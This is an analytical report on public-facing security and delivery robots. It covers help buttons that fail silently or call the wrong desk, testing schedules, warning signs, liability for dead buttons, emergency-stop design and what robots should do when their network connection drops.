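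Research on driverless vehicles offers a reason to separate fleet oversight from support for individual robots. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that one person can't support a single vehicle and oversee the whole fleet at once, because understanding each situation takes too much mental effort. The framework assigns oversight to a fleet manager and has each remote operator deal with one vehicle at a time. It allows one person to switch between the roles in a small fleet, and most security robots today are in small fleets.

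Researchers have not settled how many machines one person can manage. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which tested people on vehicle requests that arrived in parallel, takes up earlier researchers' question of how many vehicles an operator can handle at most and how much time is lost in switching between them. Handling time should include this switching time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to work out which car park they are looking at and what has happened there, the handling time in the example rises from three minutes to three minutes and 20 seconds, and the load rises from 2.5 to about 2.8. With four operators, the mean wait would rise from 38 seconds to about 69.

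None of this shows how many patrol robots one operator can safely handle, and no company appears to have published a test of this. A client could run its own test by having staff press a few of the robots' help buttons while operators watch a normal evening's video, and timing the answers as the number of robots per operator increases.

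## Help buttons that are disconnected, broken or missing

A help button that rings in the wrong office or doesn't connect to anyone usually looks the same as one that works, and most people first press one when something has already gone wrong.

### Five conditions

| Condition | How it comes about | What a person in danger notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never connected | The robot starts work before anyone has set up the line or the number | Nothing, or an error message |
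| Connected to the wrong desk | The client chose a number whose staff cannot send the right help | Ringing, or a polite person who has to look up another number |
| Failed silently | A part breaks and nobody responsible knows | A normal-looking button, then silence or endless ringing |
| Switched off on purpose | Staff disable it for repairs or because of pranks | The same as a button that nobody ever connected, unless there is a sign |
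| Absent by design | The maker or the client decided against a button | Nothing to press, though the person may search for it |

A site owner normally knows when a help button is not yet connected, is switched off or was never installed, and can tell the public. Only testing helps with a silent fault, because nobody can post a warning until somebody finds it. When a button calls the wrong desk, the client chose the number but may never have asked what the people answering it can do.

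Fixed emergency phones, the blue-light pillars and intercoms on campuses, roads and station platforms, have most of these problems. A former security officer told The Collegian, the University of Tulsa's student newspaper, that some campus phones played a message that the call could not be completed as dialled, which suggests they were set to dial a wrong number or none. The Spectrum, the University at Buffalo's student newspaper, listed seven broken phones, one of which needed a new microphone. In early 2025 National Highways, which runs England's motorways, switched off up to 14% of the cameras, signs, signals and sensors on motorways without a hard shoulder, to avoid interference from roadworks. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) notes that the company took other measures to protect drivers while the equipment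 was off.

The help button on the New York police robot had two faults. It called a helpline that could not send officers, and the call-taker heard nothing. If only the number had been corrected, the calls would have reached the police, who would also have heard nothing.

### Why a dead button can be worse than none

A person who presses a help button that doesn't work may lose only a few seconds if nothing happens. Ringing keeps people waiting longer, as it did in Huntington Park, and a recorded notice or a light that comes on probably keeps them waiting longest, because it looks like progress.

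Most of the harm comes from the belief that help is on its way. Suppose one person gives up on the button after 15 seconds and phones 911, while another thinks the call went through and waits five minutes before having doubts. The same fault has delayed the second person 20 times as long. Bystanders may also hold back when they see somebody at an emergency button and assume that help is coming.

People may also go out of their way to reach a button that doesn't work. The Eagle's *Blue light tower malfunctions contribute to a ‘false sense of security’* (2023) reports that in October 2023, one of the broken emergency phones at American University in Washington, DC, was in an amphitheatre in one of the most secluded parts of campus. A student who ran there to escape someone would have ended up further from other people and still without help. A person trying to reach a robot may not have to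 go as far, but might have to chase it.

A dead help button is worse than no button only if the person would otherwise have done something more useful. In an unverified complaint on a page headed National Highways (2022), a driver describes breaking down with his wife and children beside a dead roadside phone. He says he had very little mobile signal but managed to call a breakdown service, which didn't come, and the family was there from 10:30 p.m. until 6 a.m. They would have been just as stuck in a lay-by with no phone.

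Disconnected or broken buttons may also discourage people from using working ones. The insurer Churchill (2024) reported that many people in Britain believe the roadside phones no longer work, although operators answer them in 9.2 seconds on average. Broken phones like the one in the lay-by may contribute to this belief, though the survey doesn't establish that.

Operators can reasonably reply that a robot with a dead button still does most of its job. Knightscope markets the K5 for patrol and monitoring, and its product description doesn't mention a help button. The robot's cameras may catch an assault that nobody reports, and an analyst who happens to be watching could speak to the victim through the loudspeaker. Such buttons are also rarely used for emergencies. The University of Mary Washington in Virginia logged 844 entries for its emergency phones between May 2015 and May 2019, and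 nine concerned something urgent, according to its student newspaper, The Weekly Ringer. After a review, the university kept the phones anyway because they made people on campus feel safer.

That is a good argument for keeping the robot on patrol, but not for leaving the dead button exposed. Covering it costs almost nothing and doesn't affect the cameras. The reply also depends on someone watching the video and on the button being the only fault. If the mobile connection has failed, the remote operator has lost the cameras and the loudspeaker too. The Virginia figures are also worrying. A phone that carries about two urgent calls a year is used too rarely for faults to show up, so without tests a dead one could go unnoticed for months until somebody needs it.

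### How often fixed emergency phones fail

No published figures show how often robots' help buttons fail, but fixed emergency phones give some idea. Official auditors have mostly examined whether staff test and answer the phones, and most counts of broken phones come from American student newspapers. Campus police at Sacramento State tested 256 phones in the last week of March 2025, and The State Hornet (2025) reported the result. Student reporters at Boston College did their own count for The Heights' *Survey Reveals 31 Blue Lights Broken Across Three BC Campuses*, and American University gave its figures to its student paper.

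| Campus | Phones | Not working | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sacramento State, 2025 | 256 | 10 | 4% | The State Hornet |
| Boston College, undated | 120 | 4 | 3% | The Heights |
| American University, 2023 | 228 | 3 or 6, in different statements | 1% or 3% | The Eagle |

Tulsa may have been much worse. One former officer told The Collegian that about a third of the phones there were dead, and another said that only about 60% worked during his three years in the job. Both spoke anonymously and from memory. They agreed that staff checked the phones every month and marked the dead ones, but that nobody repaired them.

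The blue light on top of a phone does not reliably show whether the phone works. At Boston College, 31 phones had unlit lights, but only four of those had dead call boxes. American University's spokesman said the light and the phone work independently, so a phone can also be dead when its light is on.

In the New York subway, the main problem was unanswered calls. Mass Transit's *New report reveals half of NYC Transit Help Point calls* (2024) summarizes an audit of six months of calls in 2023 from the system's 3,016 help intercoms. Staff failed to answer 1,198 emergency calls from riders. The causes included a technical glitch, uneven staffing and a lack of procedures, which auditors had recommended fixing in 2016. New York City Transit did not know how large the problem was. Half of the 140,698 calls were mischief, and call-takers answered in order of arrival, so someone reporting an injured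 passenger could wait behind prank callers.

Unlike robots, lifts are inspected for a working phone, but an audit by the New York State Comptroller found that private inspectors in New York City overlooked 29 violations, one of them a dead lift phone. Another of the Comptroller's audits found that 75 of 85 property owners in New Rochelle, north of the city, had not filed their inspection reports. The reports that owners did file listed serious deficiencies, including lifts with no emergency phone.

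American veterans' hospitals had a similar problem with panic alarms for staff. Their inspector general found that 11% of the alarms in high-risk areas of outpatient clinics had never been tested, and that managers and hospital police typically didn't know the testing rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleanliness issues exist at many VA facilities, report finds*. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Audit of Emergency Management and Life Safety Programs* (2025) concluded that Metro's station inspections neither identify nor resolve defects in safety equipment. An earlier internal review had sampled 15 inspections and found 11 still "in progress" with no date for a second visit. If trained inspectors on a fixed schedule miss defects, a client shouldn't expect to find a robot's faults by chance.

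### One press in 18

A help request depends on several things working at the same moment. Suppose that a robot's button and wiring work 99.9% of the time, its mobile connection 98%, the software that places the call 99.5%, and that someone is at the desk 97% of the time. All of these numbers are invented. Each looks respectable, but a press succeeds only if every link holds, so the chances multiply:

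0.999 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.97 = 0.945

About 5.5% of presses fail, or one in 18. A client who reviews each supplier's figures separately would never see that number.

Improving the best link is pointless, since a perfect button would still leave about one press in 18 failing. Backing up the weak links works much better:

| Change | Presses that fail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 18 |
| A second desk, also staffed 97% of the time | 1 in 37 |
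| A second desk and a second mobile network, also up 98% of the time | 1 in 137 |

The multiplication assumes that the links fail independently. This hardly matters for the single chain, where 5.6% of presses would fail if the failures never overlapped and 3% would fail if they overlapped as much as possible. It matters a great deal for the backups, because two mobile networks that share a mast, or two desks in a building with one power supply, fail together, and the second then adds almost nothing. San Francisco's blackout knocked out mobile service and overloaded Waymo's remote staff on the same evening.

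Averages can also hide the worst hours. A guard who is away from the desk 3% of the time is away for about five hours a week. If those hours all fall between midnight and 6 a.m., the desk is staffed only 88% of the time at night, when the robot is most likely to be the only thing around to ask.

### Tests and silent faults

Suppose one silent fault a year disables a robot's help button, and staff fix it as soon as a test finds it. The fault is equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average the button doesn't work for half the interval. That is about 15 days a year (4%) with monthly tests, and half an hour a year (about 0.006%) with hourly tests.

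The intervals on campuses and roads vary widely. Florida Atlantic University's *Facilities Management* page describes weekly inspections of emergency phones. The Scottish Government maintains its roadside phones every three months, and Sacramento State tests twice a year. The invented fault rate gives these results:

| Interval between tests | Share of the year with a dead button |
| --- | --- |
| Six months | 21% |
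| Three months | 12% |
| One month | 4% |
| One week | 1% |
| One day | 0.14% |
| One hour | 0.006% |

(At six months the half-interval rule would give 25%. The true figure is lower because a button that is already dead cannot fail a second time.)

Fixed phones appear to fail much less often than once a year. A test at Sacramento State found 10 of 256 phones dead. If all of them had worked at the previous test six months earlier, that is one fault per phone every 12 or 13 years. Help buttons on robots probably fail more often, because robots shake, get wet, drive through areas with no signal and receive software updates, but how much more often is unknown.

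A broken help button remains a danger after the fault is found. Five of Sacramento State's ten dead phones were still out of order on 9 April, about two weeks after the tests, and there was no date for their repair. If a repair takes ten days, one fault a year leaves the button dead for 2.7% of the year, however often anyone tests it. At Mary Washington, a check on 1 September found a phone with no dial tone, according to a police report quoted in The Weekly Ringer's *Blue Light Phones Fail Safety Tests*, and the phone was dead all month. The article blames the monthly testing schedule, but an out-of-order sign on 1 September would have been more useful than more frequent tests.

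### What an automatic check can miss

Some owners now rely on software to find faults. In 2024 Knightscope announced that its software would monitor 518 emergency call boxes for New York's fire department, in four of the city's five boroughs. Knightscope says owners get a daily email on the state of every box and alerts when a fault occurs, so they don't have to test each box in person. The company doesn't say how many faults the software has found or missed. It also claims that 911 dispatchers cannot locate callers on mobile phones, although American mobile carriers have to send a location with 911 calls.

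Live monitoring of help buttons is sound and not new. By 2017, software monitored 2,633 help intercoms in the New York subway, and staff opened a repair ticket for any alert that lasted longer than 15 minutes, according to an audit by the New York State Comptroller. The auditors still objected that there was no preventive maintenance schedule. Texas A&M University adopted live monitoring on its Galveston campus after years of broken phones. *Calling for help is now more reliable than ever* (Yarbrough, 2025) reports that 11 of the 13 phones had been upgraded.

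The simplest automatic check is a short signal that the device sends to a server at set times. If the signal arrives, the software marks the device as online. This shows that the power, modem and network work, but it does not test the microphone. A robot with a waterlogged microphone could pass every check, and an operator answering a help call would hear only silence. The check also does not test whether the button's contacts close, the loudspeaker works, the device calls the right number or the person who answers knows what to do.

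A check that places a real call tests more, unless a computer answers and records only that the call connected. To test the sound, the robot can play a short tone through its loudspeaker, pick it up with its microphone and send it over the call. Software at the other end then compares the tone it receives with the original. A weak or missing tone means the microphone, loudspeaker or call has a fault. The test takes a few seconds and is best run when nobody is near.

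A system can be online and still miss events it is meant to detect. On England's motorways, radar warns control rooms of vehicles that have stopped in a live lane. In 2025 the system was available, meaning that it was running without faults or outages, 98.7% of the time. When National Highways compared its alerts with a day of camera footage from each of 25 stretches, the radar had caught 786 of 926 stopped vehicles, or 85%, and missed about one in seven. Both figures met their targets, since the Office of Rail and Road accepts that radar will miss some vehicles.

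People therefore still have to test the button by pressing it. Suppose that a button has one silent fault a year and that an hourly software check detects four out of five such faults. The rest, such as a stuck button or a wrong number, show up only when a person makes a test call. With monthly test calls, the button is dead about 0.8% of the time, or three days a year. Weekly calls would reduce this to about 0.2%. Running the software check every minute instead of every hour would make almost no difference, because almost all of the dead time comes from faults that the software cannot detect.

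Some faults occur only at certain times or in certain places. Water in underground pipes corroded the wires of one university's emergency phones and made their connections intermittent, according to Basuljevic, in *Emergency blue light phones deteriorating*. A robot's help button can similarly fail in a corner of a garage where the signal drops out. A monthly test beside the charging dock would miss this, so the tester should press the button in a different place each time.

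The New York State Comptroller's *Selected Aspects of Subway Station Safety* (2017) concluded that there was limited assurance that the subway intercom system worked, because officials had no written record for nine of 82 sampled test calls. By 2023 staff were testing each intercom about once every 18 days on average, over the six months that the later audit covered, but emergency calls still went unanswered. A test call on a quiet morning is weak evidence of whether calls will be answered when the call centre is short of staff.

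### Rules for launch, labelling and withdrawal

**The robot should not go on patrol until its help button has been tested end to end.** The tester presses the robot's own button at the site where it will patrol and speaks in a normal voice. The person who answers repeats what the tester said, names the robot's location and says whom they would send. The tester should do this at the far ends of the patrol route and once in the middle of the night, and should let one call go unanswered to see whether the fallback starts. If calls can be routed to 911, the tester has to agree on a time with the local emergency centre beforehand. The test takes an evening and would very probably have exposed the problems in Huntington Park and New York.

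The test needs repeating after any change to the chain, such as a software update, a new phone plan, a move to another site or a switch to another guard company. The guard company is easy to forget because nothing on the robot changes, but the robot may still be calling the firm that lost the contract.

**Staff should cover or remove a dead button the same day.** A cover works better than a notice beside the button, which a frightened person may not read. At American University, the "out of service" sign on one phone was ripped, stained and almost illegible. The university said someone had removed the signs from four others, and three of those got new signs only after student reporters asked. One phone's light flickered above its notice, so the phone seemed to be in service from a distance. Buffalo put bags over two dead phones, which looked ugly but was effective. On a robot, staff should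 cover the button with an opaque, locked panel, switch off its light and remove any lettering that tells people to press it.

If the client has not yet decided who should answer the help button, the robot should arrive without one or with the panel already fitted. A button that a client switches off because of pranks should also be removed or fitted with the panel. Otherwise, people who might need the button won't know that it doesn't work.

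The robot should show whether its help line works. A light on the button can do this if it comes on only after a recent successful check and goes off by itself when a check fails. A light wired straight to the battery would stay on through almost every fault that matters. The check should include the tone test, or the light will come on even if the microphone doesn't work. People may not know what an unlit button means, so the robot also needs a message such as "This robot cannot call for help. Call 911."

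**A sign should give the number to call and the location to tell the operator.** In April 2023 a line fault disabled the roadside phones on part of the M25, London's orbital motorway. Electronic signs above the road read "No SOS phones for 4 miles", drivers were told to call 999, extra patrols went out and the control room watched the cameras more closely, according to ITV News' *Drivers warned SOS phones down on section of M25 smart motorway* (2023). The signs told drivers about the fault before they needed a roadside phone, and the patrols covered drivers who had no phone of their own.

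For a patrol robot, the sign should be on the machine and at the entrances to the site, since the robot may be elsewhere. A sign that reads "In an emergency call 911. You are in the Mill Street garage, level 2" is useful even when the button works. It should also give directions to the nearest staffed desk or public phone for people without a phone. The operator has to check mobile coverage before putting up a sign that tells people to call. *SOS Phone out of order* (2024), a complaint to the motorway company National Highways, concerned a phone that the writer thought had been dead for six months or more. The phone was in a mobile black spot, so a sign telling people to call 999 would have been useless.

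**The client should withdraw the robot when it loses its connection to the remote operator.** Without the connection, the operator can't see what the robot is doing, speak through it or move it out of someone's way, yet the robot still looks as if someone is monitoring it. A robot with a broken help button can keep patrolling if the button is covered.

Connections often drop for a few seconds, particularly underground, so the rule needs a delay. The robot could turn off the button's light as soon as the line drops, return to the last place with a signal after a minute, and go back to its dock if the line is still down after five. A K5 covers about 80 metres a minute at top speed, so most robots in a garage would be parked within about ten minutes. A robot that can't reach its dock safely should stop clear of doors, ramps and dropped kerbs, with its notice showing. The client then needs a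 guard on foot to cover for the robot, much as the motorway company used extra patrols.

When a robot is withdrawn, the site loses its cameras and whatever deterrence it provides. Staff at a site that depends on them will be tempted to send the robot out anyway. It is easier to settle in the contract when a robot must be withdrawn than to leave the decision to a night manager.

### Who answers for a dead button

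At Sacramento State, four of the ten phones that didn't work were at Hornet Commons, a student housing complex. The campus police said that they weren't responsible for those phones and tested them only as a favour, and the complex declined to comment. A robot involves more parties than a campus phone: the maker, the client, a mobile network and sometimes a guard company. Each can plausibly think that another is responsible for the button.

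To prevent this, the lease should list a working button as part of the service. It should also specify the number the button dials, who may change that number, when the button is tested, how quickly it must be repaired, and how much the fee is reduced while the button is out of order. Huntington Park's order form had no entry for the number, so the city would have had trouble showing that Knightscope had broken any promise about it.

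The lease should also require each party to report faults to the others at once. In 1979 a British minister told Parliament that the Post Office maintained the emergency phones on some stretches of motorway but was not required to tell his department about defective ones (Hansard, 1979). Similarly, a robot maker's software may detect a dead line that the client's staff cannot see, and without such a clause the maker may not have to tell them.

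Operators have only a weak duty to tell the public whether a help button works or whom it calls. American universities have to publish an annual safety report that summarises their emergency response systems, but American University's report for 2023 doesn't mention the faulty phones. New York's surveillance law did not require the police to publish the number their robot dialled. In the United States, a company that advertises a working emergency button and knowingly rents out broken ones could face claims of deceptive advertising, but this wouldn't cover a city that says it never advertised the button, as Huntington Park does.

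Nobody in the United States has a general duty to provide help buttons in public places, but an injured person may still have a claim against someone who offered protection. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, people who undertake to protect someone else, paid or unpaid, can be liable for physical harm if they fail to take reasonable care and their failure either increases the danger or harms someone who relied on them. Section 324A extends this to third parties, which would include a passer-by who presses a button that a maker provides under contract to a shopping centre.

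The closest precedent is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a tug ran aground near Louisiana and its owner blamed a Coast Guard lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and ships relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, notice when it failed, and repair it or warn people. Those duties fit a help button well, and a client that logs regular tests and covers a dead button would be in a much better position than one that does neither.

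In *The Eagle*, a student newspaper, the lawyer Steve Bienstock applied similar reasoning to campus phones. In his view, a phone that doesn't work creates no liability by itself, but if a student ran to one, pressed the button, got no response and was then assaulted, the false sense of security that the university had allowed could amount to negligence. This is one lawyer's opinion, but it agrees with the *Restatement*.

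Courts would probably treat the five conditions differently. A client that switched the button off and posted no sign is in the worst position, because it knew about the danger. If the button had a silent fault, the dispute would be about whether the client tested it often enough to find the fault. If nobody ever connected the button, the court would have to decide whether the client had taken on any duty. Huntington Park's police chief could say that the city had promised nothing, but the injured person could point to a visible alert button on a machine with POLICE written on it. If the robot has no button, the injured person has little to rely on unless the advertising promised a way to reach help.

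Suing a city is harder than suing a shopping centre. American courts generally hold that the police owe protection to the public as a whole and not to any particular person, and California shields cities by statute from liability for failing to provide police protection. New York allows an exception when officials have promised to help a particular person. In *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), a 911 call-taker told a woman who had reported a burglar that the police would come right away, then sent them to the wrong address. She was killed, and her family won. But New York's courts look for direct contact between the victim and someone working for the city, which a person who presses a dead button has not had. A city may therefore face more liability when the wrong desk answers a call and promises help than when the call reaches nobody.

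The injured person also has to prove that the button's failure made a difference. If a companion was already phoning 911, as may have happened in Huntington Park, the failure may have caused no delay. The robot's log of button presses would usually settle this. The maker or the client holds that log, and the lease should require them to keep it.

The press accounts of Huntington Park and Times Square mention no lawsuit over the button, so applying these cases to robots requires inference. The maker could also face a product liability claim if the button was defective or came without a warning. Leases often settle which party ultimately pays, but the maker's promise to cover the client's losses is worth little if the maker is insolvent. Knightscope's auditors have doubted that it can stay in business. A client should ask for proof of insurance that covers a failed call for help.

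## Stopping the robot or taking control of it

An override must work when the network is down, so the controls that protect the people closest to a robot must be on the robot. A K5 moves at up to 1.3 metres per second, which leaves little time to use them.

### Four layers of control

A protective stop is a halt that the robot's own safety system triggers, for instance when a sensor detects a leg too close to the wheels. It prevents most collisions, but it isn't an override because no human is involved. An emergency stop is a control, usually a red mushroom-shaped button, that a person presses to halt dangerous motion. Someone must then deliberately reset it. A remote operator can also stop the robot over the network or steer it.

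| Layer | Motors and brakes | Loudspeaker and help line | How the robot moves again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective stop | Motors slow the robot and usually keep their power | Stay on | By itself, once the way is clear |
| Emergency stop | Motors lose power, at once or after braking, and the brakes hold | Should stay on | Someone resets the button, then gives a separate start command |
| Remote stop | Motors slow the robot and hold it still | Stay on, so the operator can speak | The operator releases it |
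| Remote driving | Motors follow the operator, but a protective stop can still intervene | Stay on, so the operator can speak | The operator hands control back to the software |

The table describes a sensible design, but some robots may work differently. The emergency stop is the control most likely to disable the loudspeaker, because the simplest way to build one is to disconnect the battery, which would also cut off a caller. The European Union's new law on machine safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), doesn't require that. It has a normal stop cut the energy to "the actuators concerned", meaning the parts that move, so a robot can lose its motors and keep its microphone, cameras and lights.

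The layers also differ in how far the robot travels before it stops. The table below uses invented delays and assumes that a K5 at top speed slows by 1 m/s every second, so it travels 0.9 metres while braking.

| Who or what stops the robot | Delay before braking | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own sensors | 0.2 s | 1.2 m |
| Someone beside it who presses the emergency stop | 1 s | 2.2 m |
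| An operator already watching the video | 2.3 s | 4.0 m |
| An operator who first has to answer a call | 20 s | 28 m |

Remote stopping is useful when a robot is still some distance from a hazard. It is too slow to protect a child who is already in front of the wheels, and even a person standing next to the robot may not stop it in time, so the robot's sensors have to trigger the stop.

### Cutting the power

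Engineers divide stops into three categories. In category 0, the machine's motors lose power at once. In category 1, the motors first bring the machine to a controlled stop, then lose power. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the motors keep their power afterwards. The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, whose standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.)

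| Category | Wheeled patrol robot | Robot that balances on legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: power cut at once | Stops if its brakes close without power, otherwise coasts | Collapses or topples |
| 1: controlled stop, then power cut | Stops smoothly, and the brakes hold it | Can crouch or sit before the power goes |
| 2: controlled stop, power kept | Holds still and can drive off again | Keeps standing, and keeps balancing |

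Cutting the power is a suitable way to stop a wheeled robot because the robot stays upright without power. But it needs brakes that a spring closes and electricity holds open, so that they engage when the power fails. Without them, a K5 that lost power on a 1-in-12 wheelchair ramp would roll downhill and, with ordinary rolling resistance, reach about 1.9 m/s after three metres, which is faster than its motors can drive it.

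A standing humanoid falls if its motors stop correcting its balance. A 35 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground would release up to 240 joules if it lost power and fell flat, compared with the 170 joules of kinetic energy a K5 has at top speed. Somebody who presses the emergency stop to protect a child could drop the robot on that child. A robot dog has less far to fall, but it can still collapse on a staircase and slide down. Boston Dynamics gives developers two kinds of emergency stop for its robot dog, Spot. One cuts motor power immediately, and the other lets the robot settle on the ground first.

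Category 1 is the better choice for legged robots, but it relies on the software that controls the legs, which may be what has failed. A robot that is thrashing because its balance software has lost track of the ground can't be relied on to sit down. The stop therefore needs a time limit, after which the power goes off whatever position the robot is in. People near a public humanoid should be far enough away that it won't hit them if it falls, and a barrier or an attendant can enforce that distance.

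### Accidents and the stops that might have helped

In 2016, a K5 knocked down a toddler at the Stanford Shopping Center. He was not badly hurt, but accounts conflict on whether the robot stopped. His mother told a local television station that the robot hit him, that he fell, and that it kept moving forward. Knightscope said that the robot stopped after the boy ran into it, that it registered no vibration alert, and that its motors showed no sign of meeting an obstacle.

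Knightscope cited the sensor readings in its defence, but they are weak evidence. A 16-month-old weighs perhaps 11 kg and the K5 weighs 190 kg, so the robot could push a child over without noticeably increasing the load on its motors. A stop triggered by motor strain would come too late for anyone that small. A pressure-sensitive strip around the base would have been better because it reacts to a light touch.

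Stopping can also make things worse if a foot is already under a wheel. If the robot's weight is spread evenly over four wheels, each presses down with about 47 kg, and the closed brakes hold the wheel on the foot. European law requires an emergency stop to trigger certain safeguarding movements "where necessary", which here could mean backing off a few centimetres. Automatic reversing is risky if someone is lying behind the robot, so the operator should decide on any such movement. The robot should also have a brake release that people at the scene can use.

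In July 2017 another K5 drove down some steps into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, DC. Knightscope said its wheels had skidded on loose bricks. A public stop button would hardly have helped, since bystanders had no reason to expect the fall and locking wheels that are already skidding doesn't improve their grip. The robot had failed to sense the ground properly. The contents list in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the main standard for such machines, has separate clauses on sensing objects and sensing the travel surface. The European law requires a robot in an open area to detect people, animals and "any other obstacle", which doesn't clearly cover a flight of steps going down.

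Two later accidents involved robots that stopped. In September 2025, a delivery robot operated by Serve Robotics moved across the path of a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, and halted, and the man collided with it. In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a Coco delivery robot that had stalled on the tracks, but nobody was hurt. Both robots would have been safer if they had kept moving for a few more seconds, and designers who assume that stopping is always safe will miss such cases.

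Humanoids have had fewer public accidents, mostly because few of them work in public. At a festival in Tianjin, China, in February 2025, a costumed humanoid made by Unitree lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and its handlers were close enough to grab it and pull it back. A robot of the same size patrolling a car park alone would have had nobody nearby to pull it back.

### Who may press stop

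The argument for a stop button that anyone can press is that people can't look up a phone number or prove that they are authorised when someone is trapped or about to be hit. They might be a parent whose child is in the robot's path, or a cleaner whose scarf has caught in a wheel.

The case against a stop button is that an intruder can press it to switch off a guard robot. The button also attracts children and drunk people, and each press may leave the robot standing until a guard walks over to reset it. If pranksters press it five times a night and each reset takes ten minutes, the guard loses 50 minutes.

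An emergency stop would help an intruder less than the intruder argument suggests, at least on the K5. The robot already stops or steers around anyone who blocks its way, so an intruder can delay it by standing in front of it. It can also be knocked over, and a man in Mountain View, California, was arrested in 2017 after doing so. The K5's value as a guard comes from its cameras and the people watching them. An emergency stop that cuts only the motors would leave the cameras running, and pressing it could also alert the operator.

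A burglar who stops the robot can rob the other end of the garage without meeting it, which is a real loss of protection on a site with one robot and no guard. Even so, the stop seems worth having, because a burglary costs money, whereas a robot without a stop may break a child's leg. The operator can send somebody in either case.

The nuisance argument is stronger and may justify two controls. A full emergency stop would cut motor power and stay engaged until a person had inspected the robot and reset it. A public hold button would bring the robot to a controlled stop, keep the brakes on, and call the operator, who would check the video and release the robot. If each release took a minute, five prank presses would stop the robot for five minutes in total. But two stop controls are harder to understand than one, and a frightened person will press whichever is nearer, so the emergency stop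 alone is better for a client with few pranks.

Members of the public should not be able to steer the robot, even if they can stop it, because someone would drive it into a road or steal it. The European law makes the same distinction for machines with several control positions. Using one position must lock out the others "except for stop controls and emergency stops", so people can stop the machine from any position but move it from only one at a time.

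This arrangement serves people less well when they need the robot to move, such as a wheelchair user facing a blocked ramp, because pressing stop would make their problem worse. They need a way to ask the robot to clear the path, by voice or with a marked button. The robot could then choose the nearest wide spot on its map and move there with its sensors still active.

### Keeping the stop and help buttons apart

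The conventions for emergency stops are unusually consistent. ISO 13850, as quoted by the industrial switch maker IDEC, requires the button to be red and any background behind it to be yellow. According to In Compliance, an engineering magazine, the American electrical standard for industrial machinery reserves the combination of red and yellow for emergency stops. Ordinary stop buttons must look different, and Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gives black, grey and white as the preferred colours for them.

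This rules out a red help button on a yellow panel, which a designer might otherwise choose because it looks urgent. The K5's help button is blue. The public hold button described above shouldn't be red on yellow either, since it isn't an emergency stop, but a parent who has never worked in a factory won't recognise a grey button as a stop control. A client that wants the public to recognise the control therefore has another reason to fit a real emergency stop, even though someone has to walk to the robot to reset it.

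ISO 13850 also recommends leaving text and symbols off the button and its background because, IDEC explains, machine operators speak many languages. Factory staff learn what the red button does in training, but a shopper may have seen one only on an escalator. The European law calls for controls that people can identify clearly, "using pictograms where appropriate", and a designer can satisfy both by putting a raised hand or the word STOP next to the yellow background. The help button has no such restriction and should carry a plain label that names who answers.

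The stop button has to be within reach of someone standing in front of the robot, walking behind it or using a wheelchair. Two buttons, one on the front and one on the back, about a metre from the ground, would suit most people. A person pinned under the robot can't reach either, so the pressure strip around the base is useful here too. The help button should be on a different face or at least a hand's width from the stop button, and have a different shape that a blind person can feel. A collar around the stop button prevents accidental presses by a passing shopping bag, but a locked or hinged cover slows people down and makes them wonder whether they may touch it.

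Some people will still press the wrong one, so the two controls should overlap in what they do:

- Pressing help halts the robot and calls the desk, as in the sequence described earlier.
- Pressing the emergency stop cuts the motors and also calls the desk, since anyone who presses it has either been in danger or has disabled the robot.

If the help button and the emergency stop both halt the robot and connect the person to a human, someone who confuses them still gets a stationary robot and a human voice. A guard then only has to walk over and reset the stop. The mistake is much more serious if the help button places a call but the robot keeps moving, or if the emergency stop cuts off the loudspeaker. The buyer can check for both faults on delivery.

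### When the connection drops

A robot that loses its network can stop at once, carry on, or go somewhere safe. Each is right in some circumstances.

| Response | When it works | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at once | An operator was steering, or the robot is unsure where it is | The robot is on a ramp, a crossing or in front of a fire exit |
| Carry on | The gap lasts a few seconds | Nobody can see the robot or stop it remotely |
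| Drive to a marked safe spot nearby | The robot's own sensors and map still work | The way is blocked |
| Return to the dock | The gap lasts minutes and the route is easy | The route passes through doors, lifts or a crowd |

While an operator is steering the robot, the time limit for a lost signal must be very short. The European law requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal, a regular message confirming that the connection is working, within a time set by the maker. A K5 at top speed travels 0.7 metres in half a second and 2.7 metres in two seconds. The shorter limit is safer but will stop the robot at every brief dip in signal, which could be every few minutes in an underground garage.

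A robot that drives itself can wait longer after losing its connection, because its protective stop doesn't depend on the network. Suppose its connection drops for longer than the limit 20 times a day, and 3% of its route lies on ramps, crossings or doorways. If it stopped wherever it was, it would block one of them about four times a week. The K5 can drive 20 metres to a marked spot in 15 seconds, which would avoid nearly all of these cases. The client should mark those spots on the map with someone who knows the building's escape routes.

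European law is unclear on whether a robot that loses its connection must stop on the spot or may first drive somewhere safe. It requires autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant", to have a supervisory function, which lets a person elsewhere receive information from the machine and give it limited orders. If this function "is not active", the machine must not be able to operate. On a strict reading, a lost connection makes the function inactive, so the robot must stop where it is, even on a railway crossing. On a looser reading, "not active" means that staff haven't switched the function on, and a lost connection is a fault covered by another clause, under which an interruption of the network "shall not lead to hazardous situations". Stopping in front of a fire exit could create such a situation. The looser reading fits the rest of the law better, but no court or official guidance appears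 to have settled the question, so a maker who sells in Europe should include the drive to a safe spot in its risk assessment.

Under another clause, the function may allow the supervisor to stop, start or move the machine only when the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or indirectly. Taken literally, this means an operator whose video froze would also lose the stop command, just when it might be needed. The drafters presumably meant the restriction to cover only starting and moving. The problem does not arise if the robot comes to a safe stop by itself when the video fails.

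### Moving a halted robot

In the San Francisco blackout, a halted Waymo car held up an ambulance. A halted patrol robot takes up much less room, but it could still block a hospital corridor or the only ramp out of a station.

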